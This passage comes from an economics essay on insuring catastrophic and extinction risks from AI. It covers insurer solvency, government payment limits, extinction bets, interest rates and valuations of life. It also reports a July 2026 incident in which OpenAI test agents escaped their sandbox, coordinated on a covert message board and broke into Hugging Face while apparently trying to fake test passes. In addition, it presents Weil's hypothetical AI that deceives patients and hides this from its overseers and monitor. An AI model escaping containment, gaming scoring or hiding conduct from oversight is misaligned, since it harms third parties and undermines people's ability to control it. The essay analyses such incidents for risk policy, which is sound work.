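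Diversification has a similar weakness. Voya's *Insurance Themes* points out that an insurer could hold Meta's shares, its bonds, a loan to one of its data centres and debt backed by its chips without realising how much of its portfolio depends on Meta. An insurer can correct that by adding up its exposure to each company, but it can't diversify away a recession. Trout and colleagues argue that even an insurer with no direct exposure to AI would suffer if confidence in the technology collapsed.

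Holding the money in a trust, as a catastrophe bond does, is the most reliable way to keep s near 100 per cent, because the policyholder doesn't depend on an insurer's solvency. But the trust's investments also have to be safe. Four catastrophe bonds got into difficulty in 2008 because the bank that had guaranteed their trusts' assets, Lehman Brothers, failed. Government securities would avoid most of that risk, though not the expense of setting aside the full sum.

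### How much could governments pay?

Governments can pay when insurers can't, as the US government did for AIG's creditors. Trout and colleagues call government the de facto insurer of last resort, because it can't convincingly promise to refuse help after a disaster. They want the industry to pay for some of that help beforehand, because expecting it gives insurers and developers less reason to prepare.

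The $182.3 billion rescue of AIG was a little over 1 per cent of annual US output. After an AI catastrophe, the government might need to borrow far more, when investors were less willing to lend. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned in July that rising public debt is reducing governments' capacity to respond to shocks. It added that markets expect growth from AI to help make that debt sustainable. If a catastrophe ended those hopes, governments would also face wrong-way risk, because their debt would become harder to sustain just when they might need to borrow more.

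A government that issues its own currency can always pay the sum it has promised, but it can't create the goods people want to buy with the money. Suppose a country produces $30 trillion of goods and services a year, and a catastrophe cuts this to $20 trillion. The government creates $10 trillion to replace the lost income, and people try to spend as much as before. They are now spending $30 trillion on goods that used to sell for $20 trillion, so prices rise by half. The $10 trillion then buys only what $6.7 trillion used to buy, so in real terms s is 67 per cent.

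Taxes and borrowing can prevent much of this inflation by reducing what other people spend. The United States approved about $5 trillion of pandemic relief in 2020 and 2021, equal to nearly a quarter of a year's output. Investors bought the debt at low interest rates, but inflation later reached 9 per cent. Economists disagree about how much the relief contributed, since the pandemic and the war in Ukraine also raised prices by disrupting supplies.

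A rough threshold is a quarter of American output, now about $7.5 trillion. A larger payment over a year or two would probably lose a noticeable part of its value to inflation, and the limit would be lower if the disaster had also reduced output. Rich countries borrowed a larger share of their output in the Second World War, but they controlled prices and rationed goods. Spreading compensation over decades would also raise the limit, but victims would have to wait longer for their money.

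At the $3 million per death assumed earlier, $7.5 trillion would compensate the families of 2.5 million people killed, less than 1 per cent of the US population. The $3 trillion of damages in the example with one million deaths is within that limit. A pandemic that killed 1 per cent of the world's population would cause about $250 trillion of damages at the same rate, roughly twice the world's annual output. Even together, governments could not pay that amount soon after the disaster without their currencies losing value.

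## Human extinction as the insured loss

Suppose a frontier developer buys a policy that pays $1 trillion if its AI causes human extinction. The average payout is again p × L × s, but s, the share of the sum insured that the insurer can still pay, is zero after extinction. The policy is therefore worth nothing whether the chance of extinction is one in a billion or one in two.

### A policy nobody could claim on

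Human extinction would leave no victims or heirs to claim compensation, no one at the insurer to pay it, and no court to order payment. The shares and bonds the insurer held would be claims on companies and governments that no longer existed. More capital, reinsurance or a government guarantee would make no difference. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, treats existential risk as an extreme case of the judgment-proof problem, and notes that governments are judgment-proof against it too.

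The policy would, however, be very profitable for the insurer. It could collect a premium every year without holding any capital, and its accounts would never show a claim, because nobody would survive to make one. Asbestos insurers also looked financially sound for decades, until claims showed that they had charged too little. Nobody could ever find out that extinction cover was underpriced, so buyers could not tell a careful insurer from a fraudulent one.

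Making the cover compulsory would not help. Insurers would compete for the developer's business, and since none would expect to pay a claim, one that charged $1 million a year would lose the contract to one that charged $10,000. The price would fall to about the cost of drafting the policy, however dangerous the developer's models were, and the insurer would have no reason to inspect them. A regulator could set a minimum premium based on its own estimate of the danger, but that would be a tax paid to insurers.

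An insurer could pay out before extinction, for instance when an engineered pathogen began to spread, while people were still alive to receive the money. But such a policy would cover the outbreak rather than extinction, and its price would depend mostly on outbreaks that people survive.

### Collapse leaves survivors

The permanent collapse of civilisation is also an existential loss, but some people would survive it and might want to claim. They would need records of what the insurer owed, a court or government that could make it pay, and money that still had value.

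Currency collapse alone can wipe out the value of an insurance policy. Germany still had courts, insurers and living policyholders in 1923, but by November a loaf of bread cost around 200 billion marks, so a 10,000-mark life policy bought before the First World War was worthless. A 1925 law restored a small part of what policyholders had lost. After a global collapse, there might be no state left to pass such a law.

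Survivors would have more use for goods than for money, and people can store goods in advance. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Arctic Norway stores crop seeds. In 2015, scientists who had lost the use of their seed bank near Aleppo in Syria's civil war withdrew seeds they had deposited in the vault. A developer could likewise pay to store food, fuel or seeds, and survivors could use them without going to court. So s can be above zero after a collapse, though nobody knows by how much.

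### A bet paid in advance

Prices other than insurance premiums, such as those of bets and bonds, can show how likely traders think an event is, provided that somebody can profit from being right. A bet on extinction seems to fail this condition, because nobody would be alive to collect the winnings.

The economist Bryan Caplan avoided this problem by paying first. In January 2017 he gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who fears that it will kill everyone. Under the published terms (Caplan, 2017), Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. The terms count the world as not having ended if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface. If Yudkowsky is right, he will have had the $100 to spend before the world ended.

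Someone who valued spending in 2017 and in 2030 equally would expect to gain from taking Yudkowsky's side of the bet if the chance of extinction were above 50 per cent, because the repayment would be less than $100 on average. But the bet doesn't show that Yudkowsky thought the chance was that high, and he said it did not necessarily express a strong view. He had lost large bets in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and he joked that he was exploiting Caplan's record to save the world.

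The economist Scott Sumner commented that the bet was just a loan, and asked whether he would have to repay his mortgage if the world ended. The objection is serious because a pessimist who can borrow from a bank at 3 per cent above inflation should do that before he borrows from Caplan, whose terms amount to about 5.5 per cent. He would repay neither loan after extinction, so his estimate of the danger doesn't affect which one is better. The risk of extinction doesn't affect Caplan's choice between lending and saving either, since extinction would make both the repayment and his savings useless to him. Caplan himself called it primarily a bet that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would stay below 5.5 per cent.

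*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a second wager, in which Caplan paid Greg Colbourn $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. That is a real return of about 20 per cent a year, which makes the bet much harder to explain as an ordinary loan. Caplan says he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and he thinks they would borrow this way if they took their own view seriously.

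Some people who predict extinction may believe it less than they say. But someone who puts the chance of extinction at 50 per cent also sees a 50 per cent chance of surviving and owing the money. The lender would also have to trust that a borrower who planned to spend the money would have twice as much in 2030. Such bets are therefore likely to stay small, and a $250 bet between two people who want to make a point is weak evidence of what either would pay if the sum mattered to them.

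### What interest rates could reveal

Because extinction would cancel every debt, its probability drops out when an investor compares two investments that pay on the same date. It matters only in the choice between spending now and spending later. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, therefore look for it in long-term real interest rates. People who doubt that they will be alive in 2050 have less reason to save for it, so borrowers must offer them a higher return. The same happens if people expect AI to make them much richer by then. In the simplest version of the theory,

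r = ρ + g/σ

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. Extinction risk adds to ρ. With ρ and g both at 1 per cent and σ equal to 1, the real interest rate is 2 per cent. A 1 per cent yearly chance of extinction would raise it to about 3 per cent. If AI instead raised growth to 30 per cent a year, the rate would be 31 per cent.

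An investor who expects other people to become more worried about extinction can profit by betting that real interest rates will rise. A 30-year bond that pays $100 after inflation costs about $55 when the real rate is 2 per cent and about $41 when it is 3 per cent. She can borrow such bonds and sell them at $55, then buy them back at $41 if growing worry pushes the rate up to 3 per cent. Other investors must become worried early enough for her to spend the money.

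In January 2023, in a blog post that became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

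Later evidence makes interest rates harder to interpret. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined US government bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. Under the theory, yields should have risen if investors had become more afraid of extinction or more hopeful about growth.

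Taken literally, a simple model implies that each release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. An extreme outcome is either extinction or an economy so rich that money no longer matters; investors would put no value on a payout in either case. The estimate fell by 2.9 points over 30 releases, so it must have started at 2.9 per cent or more. At that rate, an extreme outcome within 30 years would be more likely than not. It is hard to believe that bond investors ever thought so, and Andrews and Farboodi turn to other explanations.

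To separate extreme outcomes from everything else, they also compare the price of an ordinary government bond with that of an inflation-protected one of the same maturity. The ratio of the two prices depends only on the futures in which money still matters, because the chance of the other futures cancels out, as it did in Caplan's bet. This ratio also changed around the time of the releases, so changing fears of extinction can't be the whole explanation.

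Investors may instead have expected AI to enrich people who own shares and hurt those who rely on safe bonds. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes Caleb Maresca's model of this kind, in which growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. If he is right, low rates don't show that investors expect nothing from AI, and rates could be low even if investors saw a considerable risk of extinction.

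Even if economists could separate these effects, they could use bond yields to estimate only how likely investors think extinction is, not how bad it would be, because an investor deciding how much to save has no reason to consider anyone else's death.

### Eight billion lives at $10 million each

Governments need a social valuation, rather than a market price, to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths. For extinction, this is the amount that people alive now should be willing to give up to make it less likely. The valuation doesn't require a payout after extinction or a trader who profits from it.

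At the US value of $10 million per statistical life, 8 billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, more than 600 times what the world produces in a year. A precaution that cut the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth $80 billion. The same precaution would reduce the expected loss to the owners of a developer worth $2 trillion, as Anthropic was on its first day of trading, by only $2 million.

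The owners would also die, which gives them another reason to be careful, but a much weaker one than it sounds. Suppose an executive values her own life at $1 billion. She would then value a 1 per cent chance of extinction as a $10 million loss, and would accept that risk for any larger personal gain. Everyone else would face the same risk and receive none of the gain.

The $80 quadrillion is neither what humanity could pay to avoid extinction nor what it would accept as compensation. The $10 million figure behind it comes from what people pay to avoid very small risks. At the same rate, they would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of death and $10 million to avoid certain death, but most people don't have $10 million. All the world's households together own around $500 trillion, less than 1 per cent of $80 quadrillion. Most people would also refuse any sum in return for certain death.

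This defect matters much less for a small change in the risk. The $80 billion for one chance in a million is $10 per person, which is well within the range of ordinary safety decisions in rich countries. But that rate is higher than people in poorer countries would pay. If the value of a life were proportional to income, the world total would be about $14 quadrillion instead of $80 quadrillion. Many people would object to valuing lives by income, but a government that uses the higher figure is no longer measuring what people would choose to spend on safety.

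Ordinary safety decisions also concern one person's death while society survives. People might pay more to avoid a disaster that would kill their children too and destroy everything they had worked for.

The largest omission from the $80 quadrillion figure is people who haven't been born. If humanity would otherwise last another million years at its present size, with 80-year lives, extinction would prevent 100 trillion lives. At $10 million each, those lives would be worth 12,500 times that figure. But this estimate depends almost entirely on how long humanity would have lasted and on whether a life that never begins counts as a loss, which philosophers dispute.

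Shulman and Thornley think governments should not rely on the value of future lives to justify spending on preventing catastrophes. If those lives count in full, they argue, reducing existential risk is worth extreme sacrifices by people alive today, and a democratic government can't adopt a policy on that basis. They find that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on prevention.

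### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Multiplying a probability by a value assumes that the answer is finite. In a 2009 paper on climate change, the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman proved that under some conditions it is not, a result he called the "dismal theorem."

The theorem starts from the fact that an extra dollar is worth more to somebody who has less. Under one common assumption, it is worth 100 times as much to a person whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's level, 10,000 times as much at a hundredth, and a million times as much at a thousandth. If the chances of those three disasters are 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, they add 1, 10 and 100 to the expected value of a dollar saved for the future. The next disaster in the series adds 1,000, and the total grows without limit as the series continues. By this reasoning, people ought to give up nearly everything today to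 have slightly more in the worst future.

Economists call such a distribution fat-tailed, because the chance of a disaster falls too slowly as its severity rises. If the chance fell a thousandfold at each step, the disasters would add 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and the total would settle near 1.1. Weitzman argued that ignorance can itself create a fat tail, and his argument applies to AI at least as well as to climate. Even if the true risks are thin-tailed, someone with little data can't be sure how spread out they are, and has to allow for extreme outcomes being much more common than they seem.

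William Nordhaus of Yale University replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that people would pay almost any amount to remove even a tiny chance of near-zero consumption, but they don't behave that way towards asteroids or other remote dangers. If the value of an extra dollar stops rising at some point, the expected loss is finite and ordinary analysis works again.

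Nordhaus seems right that infinity is a product of the formula. But setting a limit doesn't remove the problem Weitzman raised, because the answer then depends heavily on the limit chosen, and no data can settle what it should be.

For AI, the theorem is a bigger problem for collapse than for extinction. If each life has a finite value, 8 billion deaths are a finite loss. But survivors of a collapse could be left with almost nothing, which the formula treats as infinitely bad and therefore worse than everyone dying. Few people would accept that ranking, which is a good reason not to trust the formula in conditions so far from ordinary life.

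### Jones's estimates

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones avoids infinite losses by giving each life a finite value and asking only what it is worth spending now. He points out that valuing a life at $10 million implies that an American should be willing to pay $100,000, more than a year's output per person, to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death. Spread over 20 years, that is more than 5 per cent of output a year, assuming the spending works.

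To allow for spending that works badly, Jones derives a formula for the best share of national output, s, to spend each year (not the s in the insurance formula):

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

δ is the chance of extinction, V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. He makes a cautious estimate by setting η to 0.01, δ to 1 per cent and V to 180, which gives 1.8 per cent of output.

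His full model lets η change with the amount spent. In the main case, there is a 1 per cent chance of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. The optimal amount to spend is then 15.8 per cent of output a year, which still leaves a 0.67 per cent chance of extinction.

| Change to the main case | Best spending, share of output a year |
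|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Chance of extinction is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Chance of extinction is 0.1% | Nothing |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's output removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Future people count, as many as are alive today | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of output, and it was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs. In 33 per cent it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. He chose the ranges for these assumptions, including an extinction risk from 0 to 2 per cent, so the averages reflect his uncertainty and are not evidence about AI. His range for extinction risk is below the median estimate in a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, which was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on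 the question.

Jones's comparison with COVID-19 doesn't depend on the model. The United States lost nearly 4 per cent of a year's output as people and businesses tried to avoid a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of the population. His case for any particular figure is weakest because nobody knows how much safety $1 trillion of AI research would buy, whereas people could see that staying at home reduced their risk from COVID-19.

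Gilson (2026) reports that Jones thinks the United States should spend at least 1 per cent of its output, or more than $310 billion a year. Jones told him he couldn't give an exact figure, but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". His model better supports the claim that spending should rise than the claim about how much. Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly finds that estimates of acceptable risk depend extremely heavily on how much people dislike risk, but that society spends far too little on AI safety even under cautious assumptions.

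### Which price is meaningless

An insurance premium for human extinction would be meaningless as a measure of risk, because no insurer would ever have to pay the claim. The premium would reflect competition between insurers, not the danger. A law that required AI developers to insure against extinction would therefore fail even if every insurer were honest and well funded. It is less clear that market prices are meaningless in the same way, because interest rates may contain information about extinction risk that economists can't yet extract.

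The objection doesn't apply to a social valuation, which a government needs to decide whether a precaution is worth its cost. A government that declines to choose a number and spends nothing has in effect valued the reduction in risk at zero. A court could use a social valuation to set damages after a near miss, and a government could use it to charge developers in advance.

In both cases someone other than an insurer would have to estimate the probability, which is much less certain than the value of the lives. Valuing lives by income changes the world total by a factor of about six, while experts who in 1957 estimated the chance of a major reactor accident differed by a factor of 10,000.

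## The July 2026 Hugging Face break-in: whether insuring small harms reduces large ones

An insurer can't compensate anyone for extinction, but it might make extinction less likely. Trout and colleagues suggest that insuring risks correlated with extinction could help control them. The argument is that small and enormous AI accidents share some causes, so an insurer that makes a developer prevent small ones to save money on claims would also reduce the danger of enormous ones.

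In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share models and data. The break-in is a good test case for the argument because the harm was limited and OpenAI and outside investigators have described the causes in detail.

### How the agents got out

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards turned off to see what the models could do at full strength. The models ran as agents, which plan and carry out tasks by themselves, inside a sandbox meant to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the service that supplied their software packages. They found login credentials of Hugging Face users that were already public online. Between 11 and 13 July, they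 used these credentials, along with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, to run commands on its production machines, gain control of parts of its network and copy private code.

Some of the test's tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

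METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fake a pass, whereas Hugging Face thought they were after the solutions. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but in their reasoning they assumed that the scoring program would also check their method. As far as METR knows, OpenAI never built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

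METR's account is limited because its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI also chose the period METR examined and could remove confidential details, though METR says it marked any removal that mattered to its conclusions.

### Who could have claimed, and for how much

Nobody has reported damage from the break-in, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), but investigating it was expensive. By early August OpenAI had used 3 million hours of AI chip time to search its records. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reports that outside experts valued this at $4 million to $15 million, and suggests about $7 million as a safe guess. OpenAI may have used chips already budgeted for research rather than spending anything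 extra. The estimate leaves out lawyers, staff time, a two-week pause in training and whatever Hugging Face spent.

Instead of suing, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the records of what its agents had done and to commit $100 million worth of computing power for Hugging Face's users to build cyber defences, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*.

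If anyone had made an insurance claim, Hugging Face's own cyber policy would have been the most likely to pay. Rosanes doubts this in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*, saying that most policies require an unauthorised human attacker or malicious code that a human deployed. The insurers in Claims Journal's story interpret coverage more broadly. QBE says that a cyber policy still covers losses if an AI event leads to a conventional cyber incident. Policies differ, but Hugging Face seems to have had a good case, since the agents used other people's credentials and ran commands without permission, as an ordinary hacker would.

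OpenAI would have had more trouble recovering its own costs. It had put the agents on its own systems and given them credentials for the package service, so an insurer might have called the episode a failed experiment rather than an attack. Karthik Ramakrishnan, who runs the AI insurer Armilla, told Reuters that the harder cases have no conventional attacker and perhaps no unauthorised use of credentials.

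If Hugging Face had sued, OpenAI could have claimed on its cyber liability cover or on a technology errors and omissions policy, which covers claims that a company's products or services failed. Forlini notes that the law is unclear on whether an agent counts as part of the company that runs it. But Hugging Face could have argued that OpenAI's staff were negligent. In May an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual activity, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

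When Rosanes wrote, neither company had disclosed a claim. OpenAI nevertheless rebuilt its test systems and shut down the model mainly responsible. No one has reported that an insurer pressed it to do so, and its prospective stock-market listing gave it a strong reason to look careful.

### Shared and separate causes

Suppose a developer has a 20 per cent chance each year of a break-in that costs its insurer $10 million. Better sandboxes would cost $500,000 a year and halve that chance. The insurer's expected loss would fall from $2 million to $1 million, so it would gain even if it paid for the sandboxes itself. The developer also has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe.

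If every catastrophe began with agents escaping from a test, and one escape in 20 led to a catastrophe, halving the escapes would also halve the chance of catastrophe, from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Society would gain an average of $5 billion a year from a precaution that the insurer wanted in order to save $1 million. But if the catastrophe began with a customer using a released model to make a pathogen, better sandboxes would not make it less likely.

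| How the catastrophe would begin | Yearly chance before | Yearly chance after |
|---|---|---|
| An escape from a test | 1% | 0.5% |
| A customer misusing a released model | 1% | 1% |
| Either of these, with equal probability | 1% | 0.75% |
| An escape by agents that can defeat the better sandbox | 1% | 1% |

In the last row the small and large accidents share a cause, but the precaution stops only the escapes that would have stayed small. Something like this happened at OpenAI. On 4 July agents overloaded the package service until it stopped working, and OpenAI discovered the agents had taken control of it. OpenAI took that installation offline, blocked the routes the agents had used and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day agents were on the internet again through a separate flaw and had started a new message board. An insurer that had paid for the outage would probably have accepted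 the same repairs, and Hugging Face would still have suffered the break-in.

Correcting the agents' training might have done more. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting past obstacles in unintended ways, and that this behaviour grew more common over one of the training runs. An agent with that habit could do the same in a bank or a hospital, so correcting it should reduce large accidents as well as small ones. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software controls it uses with customers could cut the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold in this test. The result is preliminary and comes from the company's own experiments, but an insurer could demand cheap precautions of this sort.

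TechSpot reports that some security researchers mainly blame human error, specifically a badly configured test environment, rather than the agents' training. If they are right, the remedy is a better configuration, which would do less to prevent other kinds of accident. OpenAI's report gives some support to both views, since the agents needed both the habit of probing and a way out of the test environment.

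The break-in is therefore decent evidence that small accidents can lead to a large one. It can't show what share of catastrophic risk arises this way, and the insurance argument depends on that share. Rosanes cites an earlier METR report documenting 44 incidents of AI agents misbehaving at several developers. More such incidents would help insurers estimate the chance of another, but as long as none becomes a catastrophe, nobody can count how many catastrophes start that way.

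Trout and colleagues cite the Closed Claims Project, which pooled medical malpractice claims and used them to develop best practices that helped reduce deaths sharply. The project began with anaesthesia, where the same failure may cause a loss of oxygen that one patient survives and another does not. Medical insurers could compare claims from both outcomes, whereas AI insurers have claims only from the smaller harms.

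### What a $50 million limit leaves out

PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* gives $50 million as the highest limit for standalone AI policies. An insurer with that limit loses the same amount from a $50 million harm as from a $5 trillion one. Its loss is min(h, L), where h is the harm and L is the limit. Similarly, a judgment-proof developer's loss in Shavell's model is the smaller of the harm and the developer's assets.

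Suppose an insurer with a policy limit of $50 million can require either of two precautions, each of which costs $400,000 a year. The first cuts the chance of a $50 million harm from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, which saves the insurer an average of $500,000 a year. The second cuts the chance of a $5 trillion harm from 0.2 per cent to 0.1 per cent, which is worth $5 billion a year to society but only $50,000 to the insurer. The insurer therefore requires only the first. The second would be worth its cost to the insurer only if the policy limit were at least $400 million.

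Exclusions make this worse, because an insurer whose policy excludes the $5 trillion harm saves nothing by preventing it. Jenny Soubra of Verisk told Reuters that parts of the industry are discussing exclusions for events in which a single model contributes to losses at many organisations at once.

The developer still has to pay for losses above $50 million, up to the value of its assets, so a low limit doesn't necessarily make it careless. A $50 million policy gives a company worth over $1 trillion little reason to be either more or less careful. But the insurer, which was supposed to add caution, has no reason of its own to worry about the largest harms.

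It also has little money to spend on looking for them. METR's investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. If an insurer put the chance of a $7 million claim at 5 per cent a year, its expected loss would be $350,000 a year, which is less than one such investigation would cost. Trout reports hearing from people in the industry that insurers give much more attention to policies with limits above roughly $100 million.

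### Schwarcz and Wolff on cyber insurers

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers would make AI much safer. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they argue from the record of cyber insurance that insurers will struggle to judge whether one AI developer is riskier than another. According to Trout, Schwarcz and Wolff expect premiums to depend heavily on easily checked facts, such as the size of the business and the industries it sells to. A careful developer could then pay much the same as a careless one of equal size, as under Friedman's formula.

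A liability insurer can save money by preventing harm or by making it harder to prove. Schwarcz and Wolff also found, more damagingly, that cyber insurers sometimes hire lawyers who bury damning information after a breach. A lawyer who expects a lawsuit may discourage investigators from putting their findings in writing. This lowers what the company owes, but it also makes it harder for everyone to learn how to prevent the next breach.

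OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike and other experts to assist its outside lawyers, an arrangement companies often use to keep findings confidential. It still published a long report, in which it conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". An insurer that expected to pay Hugging Face's damages would have had good reason to want that phrase removed. More insurance might therefore have left the public with less information about this incident, though there is no evidence either way.

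Trout accepts that burying information is the worst way regulation by insurance can fail. He thinks strict liability would help, because a developer that owes damages regardless of how careful it was gains less by hiding its carelessness. Trout and colleagues also want insurers to ask for a structured forensic report before settling a major claim, and governments to require disclosure of severe incidents. Required disclosure seems more useful, since a report that stays in an insurer's files doesn't help other developers.

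Trout replies that a government agency would also struggle to price the risk, because nearly all the expertise is inside the AI companies. Insurers can also refuse to cover a customer that doesn't take a particular precaution, as cyber insurers do when they require a second proof of identity at login. This works when somebody already knows what the precaution should be. Delangue told Forlini that constantly checking agents' records sounded like "101 of agent monitoring", so an insurer might have required this of OpenAI even without being able to estimate the chance of a break-in.

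Trout thinks even a crude premium can do some good. If the premium rises with the scale of a developer's operations, the developer has a reason to do less of whatever is dangerous, though not to do it more carefully. He considers this worthwhile because competition may be pushing developers to do too much as well as to take too little care.

### Narrow and deep cover

Trout mainly argues that the effect of insurance depends on what it covers. He describes a bad mandate as broad and shallow. It would require many developers and their business customers to insure against all sorts of harm, with limits of about $100 million and many exclusions. Insurers would spread their attention over thousands of customers, put modest effort into setting prices and wait to learn more from claims. He expects such a law to do "little if anything" for total welfare. His employer sells AI insurance and would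 gain customers from a broad mandate, so his criticism of one is some evidence of his objectivity.

He would prefer to require cover only from the few developers at the frontier, and only for specified catastrophes, with limits of about $2 billion or more. Insurers could not exclude biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure, and a developer could not meet the requirement through a captive insurer that covered nobody else. With that much at stake, insurers could not rely on claims to learn the odds, and would have to press developers to prevent a catastrophe.

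He draws some evidence from pollution insurance. In the studies he cites, cover for small and frequent pollution sometimes led to more harm, or at best reduced it slightly, while cover for catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, seems to have reduced harm. The comparison with AI is loose, though, because a leaking tank is a familiar danger with known remedies, such as replacing it, and an insurer can often pay for much of the clean-up.

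Trout doesn't expect the market to offer such cover without help. Based on conversations with insurers, he thinks a few might sell limits of a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit. He expects nobody to sell limits much above $500 million. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, as the owners of nuclear plants did, and would threaten to make insurers provide the cover jointly if the developers failed to agree.

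A $2 billion limit would make the second precaution in the earlier example worth $2 million a year to the insurer, which would then require it. But the insurer would still lose no more from a $5 trillion harm than from a $2 billion one. Trout replies that an insurer facing ruin already has every reason to be careful, and that safety work probably stops increasing much once the possible damage is large enough. That is convincing if the same precautions prevent both $2 billion and $5 trillion accidents. If they differ, a higher limit only moves the problem of separate causes to larger losses.

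He also concedes that insurers find it harder to reduce losses that someone causes on purpose. Narrow and deep cover might therefore help most with agents that escape a developer's control, and least with a customer who wants to start a pandemic.

The Hugging Face break-in would fall far below any threshold for catastrophe, so a policy limited to catastrophes might exclude the best warning that insurers have had. Trout's earlier nuclear-style plan avoids this because its definition includes events that "easily could have caused" a catastrophe, but somebody would have to decide whether the break-in was such an event. The agents proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, but it never went into use. Many companies download models from the site, so malicious code there might have spread widely. However, METR found that the agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the two reports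 suggests that spreading malicious code would have helped them.

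## Gabriel Weil's proposal: punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, would let a jury decide how close an accident like the Hugging Face break-in came to catastrophe, and make the developer pay for that risk as well as the actual harm. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that courts can't collect damages after the worst disasters, so they have to collect them earlier, after near misses.

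In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says lawsuits could not make a developer pay in full for extinction, or for any disaster that would stop the courts from working or bankrupt the developer. But if a similar failure first causes a small amount of harm, the developer can still pay, so Weil would add punitive damages for the larger risk to that case.

The charge would take the form of punitive damages, which a court awards on top of the victim's compensation. American courts mostly use them to punish outrageous conduct. In 1998 Shavell and another economist, Mitchell Polinsky, argued that courts should instead use them to make up for cases in which injurers escape liability. If only one victim in ten sues, for example, that victim should recover ten times her loss. Weil extends this to catastrophes, after which nobody could collect in full, and to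 harm that hasn't happened yet.

### The deceived patients

Weil imagines an AI system that has to recruit patients for a clinical trial of a risky drug. Too few people volunteer, so the system deceives or coerces others into taking part. It hides this from its human overseers and from a weaker AI system that monitors it. The drug makes the patients ill, and they sue.

The harm could have been much worse. It may have been limited because the system's goal was only to finish this one trial, or because it planned only a short way ahead. But whoever deployed the system could not have been confident beforehand that it would fail in such a limited way.

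Suppose 100 patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that catastrophe is $2 billion, so each patient receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as the $100,000.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a general formula for one plaintiff's share:

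S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

| Term | Meaning | Value for one patient |
|---|---|---|
| S | The plaintiff's punitive damages | $20 million |
| N | The uninsurable harm to be expected from the defendant's conduct, judged at the time of that conduct | $2 billion |
| CP | The plaintiff's compensatory damages | $100,000 |
| CT | The total compensable harm from the defendant's conduct | $10 million |
| EP | The elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury | 1 (assumed) |
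| EA | The average elasticity for all the compensable harms | 1 (assumed) |

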